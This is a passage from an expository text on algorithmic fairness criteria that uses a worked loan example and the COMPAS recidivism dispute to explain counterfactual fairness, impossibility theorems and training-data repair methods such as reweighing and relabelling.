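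People would also disagree about what the arbiter should look for. Suppose two applicants have the same income, but one would earn more if employers had not discriminated. Dwork and colleagues normally compare people as they are, whereas *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) compares them as they would be in a world without discrimination. This choice is much the same as the one between "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal".

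Ferrara uses a form of individual fairness that needs no measure of distance between people. It chooses among possible solutions by lottery, with the odds set to maximize the lowest chance anyone has of a good outcome. Ferrara applies this to route planners, which can send all the passing trade to businesses on the shortest route. Choosing at random among slightly longer routes spreads customers more widely. Under the same rule, a lender with money for 900 loans would have to give all 2,000 applicants a 45% chance, whether or not they were likely to repay, and would expect to lose 54 units. To avoid this, someone would have to decide who is eligible, which again means judging who is relevantly similar.

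### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask how the same person would have fared in another group. A decision is counterfactually fair to an applicant if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to a different group. Working this out requires a causal diagram, in which each arrow means that one thing affects another. Their diagram for loans looks roughly like this:

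```
Group membership ──────┐
Employers' prejudice ──┼──► Employment ──► Repayment
Qualifications ────────┘
```

Here prejudiced employers turn down qualified people from group B, and people without jobs default more often. Even a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would fail this criterion, because some of the people it refused would have had a job and repaid if they had belonged to group A. The simplest way to pass is to use only factors that group membership does not affect, such as qualifications in this diagram.

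Suppose the lender looks at income instead of employment. Half of group A earn $50,000 and half earn $30,000, while half of group B earn $40,000 and half earn $20,000. The lender approves anyone who earns more than $45,000, so it refuses an applicant from B who earns $40,000. To check whether this is fair, an analyst takes three steps:

1. Infer the applicant's background circumstances. If prejudice takes $10,000 off every income in B, this is someone who would otherwise earn $50,000.
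2. Change the applicant's group to A, leaving the background circumstances alone.
3. Recalculate the income, which is now $50,000, and the decision, which is now approval.

The refusal was therefore unfair. The income has to change along with the group, but *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the criterion as changing an applicant's race or gender while all other attributes stay constant. Any lender that ignores group membership, including this one, would pass that version.

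Ignoring group membership can create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine that aggressive drivers and members of one race both prefer red cars, although no race has more accidents than another. An insurer that looks at car colour but not race will overcharge careful drivers of that race. If it knows both, it can correct for the difference in taste.

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on survey data from 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The errors of their two fair models were 5% and 6% larger than those of a model that also used race and sex directly. But they believed the first-year grades were biased, so a looser match to them is not necessarily a fault. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness*, show that under plausible conditions a counterfactually fair model is the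 most accurate one on unbiased data.

### Could the applicant have belonged to another group?

The verdict on the $40,000 applicant depends on a claim nobody can check about what the applicant would have earned in group A. Group membership might instead affect people in opposite ways, so that those in B who earn $20,000 would have earned $50,000 in A, and those who earn $40,000 would have earned $30,000. This is less believable, but the lender's records would be identical, and the lender would refuse the applicant in either group. Kusner and colleagues accept that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data, and say that analysts should treat their causal models as provisional.

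Under the first, more believable story, the fair rule is to approve the better-paid half of each group, so both groups have a 50% approval rate. These equal rates follow from a general result. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) proves that a counterfactually fair classifier also satisfies demographic parity, and that any classifier with demographic parity needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair.

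This equivalence requires the two groups to have the same mix of background circumstances. If only the best-qualified members of B apply for loans, for example, decisions that exclude the effects of group membership will approve B's applicants at a higher rate. Anthis and Veitch find that the causal diagram determines which group metric, if any, matches counterfactual fairness. A lender that adopts counterfactual fairness to avoid relying on group averages may therefore still equalise one of them across groups.

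Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to treating group membership as a separate cause. Each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a mechanism that someone could in principle change without disturbing the others. For the Berkeley admissions case, analysts draw one arrow from sex to department choice and another from sex to admission, then imagine changing the sex on an application while keeping the department the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this treats sex as a bodily trait like shoe size, which exists apart from its effects. In their view, many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society, and without those meanings, sex discrimination would be no different from mistreating people because of their shoe size.

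Kusner and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They treat a change of race as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, some of which researchers can actually make, for example by randomising the names on job applications. This is a good answer to narrow questions, such as whether a lender would have approved the same form under another name, because an experiment can settle them. It is much less clear what the applicant would have earned after a whole life in the other group, and counterfactual fairness often depends on that. Kasirzadeh and Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), point out that analysts must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how close each is to ours, so counterfactual fairness also needs a judgement of distance.

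### Overlapping groups

Group averages can also hide what happens to people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose an employer has 500 applicants in each of four categories and hires at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| White applicants | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks race and sex separately can find perfect parity even when an employer hires Black women at less than half the rate of White women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this problem intersectionality in 1989, and *Gender Shades* reported separate results for darker-skinned women for the same reason. Dwork and colleagues note that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets, but they leave preferential treatment of overlapping groups to future work. Their rule that similar people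 be treated similarly protects Black women in principle, because it applies to every pair of applicants. But that protection depends on how well similarity is measured between members of different groups, and they thought those comparisons in particular would need human judgement.

Auditors who checked every combination of attributes would soon have too few people in each. Two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 combinations, so a lender with 2,000 applicants would have an average of 25 in each. If it approved 10 of the 25 in one combination, or 40%, compared with 60% in the group approved most often, it would fail the four-fifths rule. But a simple Bayesian calculation puts the underlying approval rate between about 23% and 59%, so the true gap could be very large or close to zero.

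Ferrara proposes replacing a fixed threshold like this one with a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group, using a Bayesian estimate when the group is small. The test also gives the smallest gap that an auditor could detect in a group of that size. If there are too few Black women over 60 for the auditor to detect even a serious gap, finding no gap is weak evidence that the lender treats them fairly. European data protection law also strictly limits access to the personal attributes that such tests require.

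### The abstraction traps

All the group and individual criteria so far apply to a classifier's decisions. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that calling software fair in isolation is a category error. They were criticising their own field. Selbst had co-written the law review article on how data mining leads to disparate impact, and two of the others had helped to prove the result about "we're all equal".

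"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five mistakes, called abstraction traps, that come from ignoring the setting in which people use a system. In the framing trap, designers check the software but not the decisions people make with it. Suppose our lender's software recommends 60% of each group for approval, and loan officers then reject a quarter of the recommended applicants in group B and none in group A. The lender approves 60% of A and 45% of B. Its approval rate for B is 75% of its rate for A, so it fails the four-fifths test even though the software's recommendations pass.

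Designers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a definition of fairness from another setting. Passing an unsuitable candidate at the first stage of hiring means an extra interview for the employer, while wrongly labelling a defendant high-risk can keep that person in jail, so the right balance of errors differs between the two settings. The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture the whole meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason is often legal, and a metric calculated from outcomes alone can't distinguish the two because the outcome is the same.

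The other two traps concern whether to introduce a system at all. People change their behaviour in response to new technology, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect. Judges who see a risk score at sentencing may start to give more weight to preventing future crimes than to rehabilitation, for which they have no score. The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer must involve technology. Selbst and colleagues want designers to study the existing system first and consider building nothing, especially when people still dispute what fairness requires or the setting is too complex to model.

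They accept that nobody can design for every social factor. They advise including at least one social element, such as the loan officers in our example, along with the technical ones. This is reasonable and takes little extra work, because a lender can count overrides as easily as approvals. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is more pessimistic about metrics. He co-wrote the textbook on fairness and machine learning, but now thinks that the statistical properties of algorithms are usually at best vaguely related to what happens to people.

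### Merit, inequality and power

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) object to the idea of justice behind the metrics. Many fairness criteria require that people with the same "merit" get the same treatment, where merit is whatever outcome the decision-maker cares about. A lender who could predict perfectly who would repay would satisfy these criteria, regardless of why fewer people in group B can repay. Kasy and Abebe conclude that such criteria legitimise inequalities that merit seems to justify.

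They also argue that fairness criteria measure only how the algorithm treats people, not its effects on the wider population. The criteria also do not measure inequality within a group. If all the loans in both groups go to people who are already well off, comparing the groups will not show it. Not every criterion has all these faults. Demographic parity, for instance, does not refer to merit.

Their alternative is to estimate how much inequality there would be with and without the algorithm. In Oxford lecture slides from 2026, Kasy illustrates this with COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. He compares the actual scores with two hypothetical sets. The first lowers each Black defendant's score by one point and raises each White defendant's by one. The second gives a 10 to everyone who reoffended within two years and a 1 to everyone else. The last column of the table shows the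 range that covers the middle half of all jail terms.

| Scores | Reoffended, among those scoring above 4 (Black / White) | Average days in jail (Black / White) | Spread of jail time in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved one point by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 23.8 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 59.9 |

Perfect prediction achieves predictive parity, but it more than doubles the spread of jail time and leaves the racial gap in average jail time almost unchanged. Adjusting the scores by race makes predictive parity worse but cuts that gap by about half. The jail figures depend on an assumption that Kasy calls "not credible, but useful for illustration", so they illustrate how predictive parity can conflict with reducing inequality but can't be used to predict what would happen in a real court. Many people would also accept a wider spread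 of jail terms if the longest went to those who would reoffend. Kasy and Abebe object that a fairness metric can build in this view of merit without anyone having to defend it.

They also ask who chooses the algorithm's objective. Our lender maximises its profit because it controls the data and the software. Fairness criteria limit how it may pursue profit but do not address whether borrowers or the public should have a say in the goal. A public lender might choose to reduce poverty instead, and would then need different labels and a different threshold.

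### Can anyone enforce a structural critique?

Defenders of metrics reply that a regulator can enforce a number. An engineer who has to keep the ratio of approval rates above 0.8 can calculate it and know when the requirement is met. The criticism that the credit system perpetuates inequality gives the engineer nothing to test, and a lender can agree with it and change nothing. The evidence partly supports this reply. Companies reduced their face programs' errors on darker-skinned women after auditors published the figures. But an enforceable number can also be the wrong one. Under the Meta settlement, the company evened out who saw its adverts while fewer people saw them.

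Structural critics have begun to offer their own procedures, and justice-centred teaching draws on their work. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea behind the abstraction traps into a method for analysing a system at four levels: the algorithm, its daily operation, the organisation that runs it and the surrounding institutions. The paper applies the method to a tender for a recommender system for public employment services and traces how omissions in the written requirements could cause problems at other levels. The tender stage is a good time to look for such problems because the agency can still decide not to buy anything. But the method produces questions without setting a standard for acceptable answers, and two analysts could reasonably answer them differently.

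Ferrara's thesis compares statistical and structural approaches. It defines structure more narrowly, as the networks and rankings that connect people, so that it can be measured. For example, systems that recommend new contacts can make popular people more central over time while minority groups stay isolated. An engineer can measure this effect, but an audit that treated each recommendation separately would miss it. Ferrara concedes that such measurements treat each platform as a closed world, and that a mathematically fair method does not guarantee fairness in the society around it.

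Kasy and Abebe's approach also produces a number, one closer to what structural critics care about than an approval rate. To calculate it for our lender, an analyst would have to estimate how each applicant's life would go with and without the loan, which is much harder than counting approvals. A regulator who accepts the whole structural critique may therefore still have to enforce approval or error rates in the meantime.

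## Which criteria can hold together

A regulator who falls back on group metrics can't simply require all of them at once. Most people learned this from a dispute over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They searched court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years for more than a minor violation, which they counted as reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts every score of 5 or more as higher-risk, so a positive is bad for the person scored, unlike in the loan example.

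| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
| Rated higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| Rated higher-risk, among those who reoffended (true positive rate) | 1,369 of 1,901 = 72.0% | 505 of 966 = 52.3% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher-risk (precision) | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |

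ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool met predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed this for ProPublica's cut-off and every higher one. ProPublica's own table shows it too, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended.

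ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals. COMPAS wrongly rated 805 Black defendants as higher-risk. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend and got 45%. Northpointe's criterion requires dividing it by the 2,174 Black defendants who were rated higher-risk, which gives 37%. The 349 White false positives come to 23% on the first calculation and 41% on the second, so the error rate is higher for Black defendants on the first and for White defendants on the second.

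When ProPublica raised its cut-off, which some critics thought was too low, and counted only scores of 8 or more as high-risk, the ratio between the two false positive rates grew to about three. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious problem, an error in how the journalists had built the dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error inflates the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

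### Why equal precision forces unequal error rates

Chouldechova showed that a gap in error rates was bound to appear. The proof needs only some counting, which is easiest to follow in the loan example. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, *pN* would repay, and the lender approves a share of them equal to the true positive rate. At a precision of 80%, every four approved borrowers who repay come with one who doesn't. In general, each one who repays comes with (1 − precision) / precision who don't. Multiplying these together gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would not repay gives

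false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

For group A this is 0.56/0.44 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.857, or 27.3%. For group B it is 0.38/0.62 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.632, or 9.7%. Both match the lender's original tables.

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ. For COMPAS, that factor is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. If precision and true positive rates had been equal, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have been 1.63 times as likely as White ones to get a higher-risk rating. The actual ratio was 1.91, so different base rates account for much of the gap. The rest comes mainly from the higher true positive rate among Black defendants.

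By the same identity, if White defendants had had the same false positive and false negative rates as Black defendants, only 51% of White defendants rated higher-risk would have reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with that rating. Northpointe's critics could then have complained that a higher-risk rating was less likely to be correct for White defendants.

When base rates differ, the identity allows all three rates to be equal across groups in only one useful case, when precision is 100%. The false positive rate is then zero in every group, and the true positive rates can also be equal. A lender could reach that precision only by finding some applicants who are certain to repay, but our lender's best applicants score 0.8.

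### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that applies before anyone sets a threshold. They require equal average scores instead of equal error rates. People who would repay must have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and people who would not repay must have the same average score, *y*, in both groups.

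If the scores are calibrated, a share *s* of the people who score *s* will repay, so their scores add up to the number of them who repay. Adding up over all the scores, the group's total score equals its total number of good borrowers, and its average score equals its base rate *p*. But the average score is also a weighted average of *x* and *y*, so

*p* = *p* · *x* + (1 − *p*) · *y*

In group A, the averages *x* and *y* are 0.714 and 0.364, and 0.56 × 0.714 + 0.44 × 0.364 = 0.56. In group B, the averages are 0.579 and 0.258.

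The groups can share the same *x* and *y* only if prediction is perfect. The equation can be rearranged as (1 − *p*) · *y* = *p* · (1 − *x*). If *x* is less than 1, dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*) gives *y* / (1 − *x*) = *p* / (1 − *p*). The right side is 1.27 for A and 0.61 for B, so the two groups can't have the same *x* and *y*. The only shared solution is therefore *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, where everyone who repays scores 1 and everyone who defaults scores 0.

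The proof holds however the scores were produced. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out that it applies equally to human decision-makers, so a court that replaced COMPAS with its judges' own risk estimates would face the same conflict.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions, but they don't guarantee it. The group from the earlier sections whose members all score 0.56 has the same base rate as A, and its scores are calibrated. But its good borrowers have an average score of 0.56, while A's good borrowers average 0.714.

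### An earlier round, in educational testing

Psychologists had reached much the same point about 45 years before. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the work back to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which made people ask whether college entrance exams and employment tests were discriminatory. T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low a result for some group, an idea close to calibration. When Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions, there was little sign of such bias. (Later and larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.)

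Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass this check and still select too few people from one group. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same for every group. For our lender, this ratio is 600/560 (1.07) in A and 300/380 (0.79) in B.

In the same year, Richard Darlington restated both criteria as correlations and proved that they conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan found the same two exceptions in 2016. By 1976 other researchers had also defined equal true positive rates, equal precision and what is now called equalized odds.

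Then the research on such definitions more or less stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the competing definitions and the lack of clarity about when to prefer one over another. Darlington had considered a criterion midway between two others and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Some researchers, including Thorndike, had come to think that the choice depended on values, which were built into the formulas without justification. Others proposed maximising expected social benefit instead of seeking parity, much as supporters of a single threshold do now.

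### Adding demographic parity

Neither of the 2016–17 proofs involves demographic parity, but it conflicts with the other criteria as well. Bargh and colleagues show why it rarely fits with equalized odds. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, then

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Under equalized odds in the loan example, the gap in approval rates is 18 points × (0.680 − 0.216), or 8.3 points (47.6% versus 39.3%). To remove that gap while keeping equalized odds, the lender would have to make the true and false positive rates equal. Good and bad borrowers would then have the same chance of a loan, so the lender's decisions would be no better than choosing at random.

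*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this result to classifiers that only come close to meeting the criteria. It limits how far the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate in each group. To calculate the limit, we add the gap in selection rates to the larger of the two gaps in error rates, then divide the total by the gap in base rates. If a regulator allowed our lender a total of 5 points, the limit would be about 28 points, because the base rates differ by 18 points and 5/18 is about 0.28. Under the lender's original decisions, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 58 points in group A and 53 in group B.

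They also prove that no score can be calibrated within both groups and have the same distribution in both when their base rates differ. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so the averages, and therefore the distributions, must differ.

However, demographic parity can hold together with predictive parity. If the lender cuts A's approval rate to 30% to match B's, 80% of approved borrowers still repay in each group. Among refused applicants, 46% would have repaid in A and 20% in B. This difference doesn't affect predictive parity, which is measured only on approved applicants, but calibration covers refused applicants too.

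### Which combinations are possible, and what they cost

In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) worked out all the possible combinations of seven common criteria for yes-or-no decisions. Five have appeared already: equal selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates, precision and accuracy. The sixth is an equal false omission rate, the share of refused people who would have repaid. The seventh, treatment equality, is an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives.

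They count a combination as possible if it can hold across a range of base rates and decisions, without requiring any number to take a special value. By this test, any two of the seven criteria can hold together, but only five of the 35 sets of three can, and no set of four can. Seven of the pairs can't be extended to a possible set of three. Those seven pairs and the five sets of three make up the 12 maximal combinations, to which no other criterion can be added.

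In the loan example, all five sets of three criteria can be met. The table gives the lender's highest expected gain under each set, and under equalized odds and equal approval rates.

| What is equal across groups | What the lender does | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, false omission rate, accuracy | Holds everyone to one threshold | 540 |
| False positive rate, false omission rate, ratio of errors | Also approves 136 people in B who score 0.2 | 458 |
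| True positive rate, precision, ratio of errors | Refuses 158 people in A who score 0.8 (equal opportunity) | 445 |
| True and false positive rates | Refuses 124 in A who score 0.8 and approves 93 in B who score 0.2 (equalized odds) | 410 |
| True and false positive rates, accuracy | Refuses 112 in A who score 0.8 and approves 187 across both groups who score 0.2 | 361 |
| Selection rate, precision | Refuses 300 in A who score 0.8 (equal approval rates) | 360 |
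| Selection rate, true and false positive rates | Approves nobody | 0 |

The last row is zero because decisions that meet all three criteria are no better than random, and the lender loses money on the average applicant. Defrance and De Bie accept that meeting all three requires an essentially random classifier, but their definition of "possible" does not require the decisions to be useful.

Counting the criteria a lender meets is a poor way to judge it. The original policy meets three without any change, and the lender could advertise it as fair on all three, yet it turns away 37% of the good borrowers in B and 14% of those in A. Equal accuracy depends heavily on the symmetry of our two scores, and a lender would seldom achieve it on real data without changing its policy.

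For COMPAS, Defrance and De Bie suggest that the most interesting criteria concern false positives, since a wrongful higher-risk rating does a defendant the most harm. Equal false positive rates and equal precision are compatible, so a court could meet both the criterion behind ProPublica's main complaint and the one behind Northpointe's reply. But by Chouldechova's identity, the true positive rates would then have to differ by a factor of 1.63. If the tool rated 80% of White reoffenders as higher-risk, it would do so for only 49% of Black reoffenders. Defrance and De Bie consider such a difference in performance undesirable, though they think people should choose criteria on ethical grounds and use performance only to rule some out.

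### Coming close enough

These results concern exact equality, which few people demand in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. When small gaps are allowed, they find many possible models with nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and precision across groups, even when base rates differ moderately. They support this with experiments on five real datasets.

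In the COMPAS data, a court that allowed gaps of up to 5 points between Black and White defendants could meet all three criteria without changing the ratings of White defendants. It could do so by rating 1,411 Black defendants as higher-risk instead of 2,174, provided that 903 of the 1,411 reoffended. Precision would be 64% for Black defendants and 59% for White ones, the true positive rates 47.5% and 52.3%, and the false positive rates 28.3% and 23.5%. This would need a separate standard for each race, and the tool would miss 998 Black reoffenders instead of 532. Bell and colleagues therefore have a point that the theorem alone need not stop a court from meeting all three criteria approximately, but a court might still refuse to use separate standards or to miss that many more reoffenders.

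Bell and colleagues also find that the number of acceptable models can rise when fewer places are available. If our lender could make only 100 loans, it might give 60 to people in A and 40 to people in B, all with scores of 0.8. Precision would be 80% in both groups, the true positive rates 8.6% and 8.4%, and the false positive rates 2.7% and 1.3%. Every gap is below 2 points, but the gap in false positive rates looks small mainly because hardly anyone gets a loan. A bad borrower in A is still about twice as likely as one in B to get one, so a regulator who measured ratios would see little improvement.

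Calibrated scores leave less room. Suppose the regulator lets *x* and *y* each differ between the groups by up to *t*, and the base rates differ by *g*. The equation for *p* then implies that in each group, good borrowers must score at least 1 − *t*/*g* higher on average than bad ones. With a tolerance of 5 points and a base-rate gap of 18, they must score at least 72 points higher, but our lender's good borrowers score only 35 points higher in A and 32 in B. If the tolerance is as large as the gap in base rates, the requirement disappears. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove more generally that coming close on every condition requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

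*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites Bell and colleagues as evidence that impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice. That seems right when base rates are close or the tolerance is large. It is less convincing for our lender, whose groups' base rates differ by 18 points and whose scores are only moderately informative.

### What the theorems leave open

The proofs show that someone has to give up a criterion, but not which one. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan say explicitly that they are not recommending how to resolve the conflict. A longer list of criteria would not resolve it either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of checks and still fail another. This result is less serious than it sounds, because their checks include every possible comparison of group averages, most of which nobody would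 care about. In the COMPAS data, they found that two well-chosen comparisons captured nearly all the difference they could measure.

Knowing what happens to people after the classifier has sorted them would help with the choice of criterion. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which everyone rated higher-risk gets a longer sentence. If the difference were 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 2.6 months more than White defendants who would not, which is 12 months times the gap in false positive rates. That is a strong reason to care about error rates in sentencing. But courts also use some risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A higher-risk rating may then be a benefit, and the people wronged are those who need help but are rated lower-risk.

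It also matters how bad each kind of mistake is. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Someone who accepts the high end will object that the 5-point compromise misses 466 more reoffenders. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is worse may welcome its 297 fewer false alarms. Data on later crimes and lost jobs could narrow this disagreement, but people would still weigh the harms differently.

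ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests to measure reoffending, so their base rates may not be accurate. If part of the 12-point gap in base rates comes from unequal policing, the precision and error rates that both sides cite are wrong too. If the true rates of reoffending were equal, a tool could mathematically meet every criterion, but building one would require better records than arrests.

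## Repairing the training data: methods and measured effects

Data repair, also called pre-processing, means changing the training data before training a classifier so that it discriminates less. A company can then usually use any learning algorithm. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) lists 123 publications on such methods. Some methods add or reweight records, and one relabels people who defaulted as having repaid.

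### More data and a corrected sample

Collecting more data has worked for face-analysis software. After the *Gender Shades* audit, IBM gathered a more diverse set of photographs, retrained its model and reported a tenfold drop in errors on darker-skinned women. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, looked for the same effect in survey records by comparing two models that predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000. One was trained on data from 1994 with 49,531 people and the other on data from 2018 with about 1.6 million. The extra data didn't close the gap in true positive rates between White and Black people, which was 11.5 percentage points with the small dataset and 14.8 with the large one. The comparison is rough, since $50,000 was worth much less by 2018.

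Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the features contain. A clear photograph contains nearly everything needed to classify it, so enough examples can push errors towards zero for every group. A few survey answers don't determine someone's income. Likewise, data on ten times as many applicants would let our lender estimate more precisely the 20% repayment rate among people who score 0.2, but the lender would need better features to predict which of them will repay.

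When some people are missing from the records, an analyst can give more weight to similar people who are present. Suppose four out of five people in group B who repaid have dropped out of the lender's files. Of the 300 people in B who should score 0.8, the files contain 48 of the 240 who repaid and all 60 who defaulted. A model that can tell the groups apart gives these people a score of 48/108, or 0.44, and the lender refuses everyone in B. If the lender counts each remaining repayer in B five times, the totals return to 240 and 60, and the score returns to 0.8.

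Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that this kind of weighting recovers the best classifier, given enough data. Each person's weight has to be the inverse of their chance of being in the records, so that chance must be known. Blum and Stangl infer it by assuming that the two groups have the same true base rate. That assumption would be wrong for our lender, which would count B's remaining repayers about ten times instead of five and overestimate B's chances of repaying. No weight can make up for missing outcomes when a whole set of people has none recorded, such as the applicants a lender refused.

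### Relabelling and reweighing the loan data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start from labels they believe reflect discrimination, such as an employment bureau's records of companies that favoured white men for senior posts. They measure discrimination in a dataset by the gap between the groups' shares of good labels, which in the loan example is 18 points (56% minus 38%). Two of their methods remove that gap from the training data completely.

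The first method, called "massaging", changes labels. Of the 2,000 applicants, 940 would repay, so equal shares would mean 470 in each group. The analyst therefore changes 90 of A's labels from "repaid" to "not repaid", and 90 of B's the other way. To do as little damage as possible, the analyst first trains an ordinary classifier, ranks everyone by its scores, and changes the labels that the scores contradict or barely support. In A, the analyst changes the labels of the 80 repayers who score 0.2 and ten of the repayers who score 0.8. In B, the analyst changes those of the 60 defaulters who score 0.8 and 30 of the defaulters who score 0.2.

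The second method, reweighing, makes some people count for more than others in training and leaves all labels unchanged. *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naive Bayes* (2022) describes it as less intrusive than relabelling. Each person's weight is the expected number of people with their group and label if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
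|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 560 | 470 | 0.84 |
| A, would not repay | 440 | 530 | 1.20 |
| B, would repay | 380 | 470 | 1.24 |
| B, would not repay | 620 | 530 | 0.85 |

Reweighing and relabelling both bring each group to 470 repayers in 1,000, but a lender that trained a new classifier on either set of repaired data would approve the same people as before. After reweighing, applicants who scored 0.8 now score 0.74 in A and 0.85 in B, and those who scored 0.2 now score 0.15 in A and 0.27 in B. No score crosses the approval threshold of 0.5, so the approval rates stay at 60% in A and 30% in B. Relabelling changes the scores by different amounts but also leaves the approvals unchanged.

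According to *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), Kamiran and Calders expect equal labels to lead to equal predictions because they assume the predictions will be close to the labels. This assumption fails for our lender's classifier, which is wrong about one person in five, so equalising the labels does not equalise its decisions.

Reweighing changes decisions only for people near the threshold. It multiplies the predicted odds of repayment by 0.84/1.20, or about 0.70, in A, and by 1.24/0.85, or about 1.45, in B. If the model can tell the groups apart, this has the same effect as keeping the original scores and approving people above 0.59 in A and above 0.41 in B. Our lender has no applicants with scores between 0.41 and 0.59, so its decisions stay the same. But in the version of the example where 300 people in B have no credit history and score 0.5, reweighing raises their scores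 to 0.59 and the lender approves them all. B's approval rate rises from 15% to 45%, with no net increase in mistakes, because half of the 300 repay.

Some learning programs can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also propose resampling. The analyst deletes 90 of A's repayers and duplicates 90 of its defaulters, and does the reverse in B. The analyst can pick these cases at random or favour borderline ones, which Kamiran and Calders found more effective.

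Other techniques create new cases by blending real ones. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, decided against SMOTE, a well-known example, because it ignores the constraints on each feature and the relationships between features. For example, the midpoint between a tenant with one child and a homeowner with two is a person with 1.5 children and a home-ownership value halfway between renting and owning.

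### Shifting the features

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, keep the labels and change the features instead, so that a feature no longer reveals anyone's group. They illustrate this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair takes three steps:

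1. Rank each person within their own group.
2. Find the score at that rank in every group, and take the median. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Give everyone at that rank the new score.

A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. The order within each group stays the same, so an employer can still pick the strongest women and men. However, Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, so a combination of features might still reveal the group. For example, income and debt might rise together in one group but not in the other.

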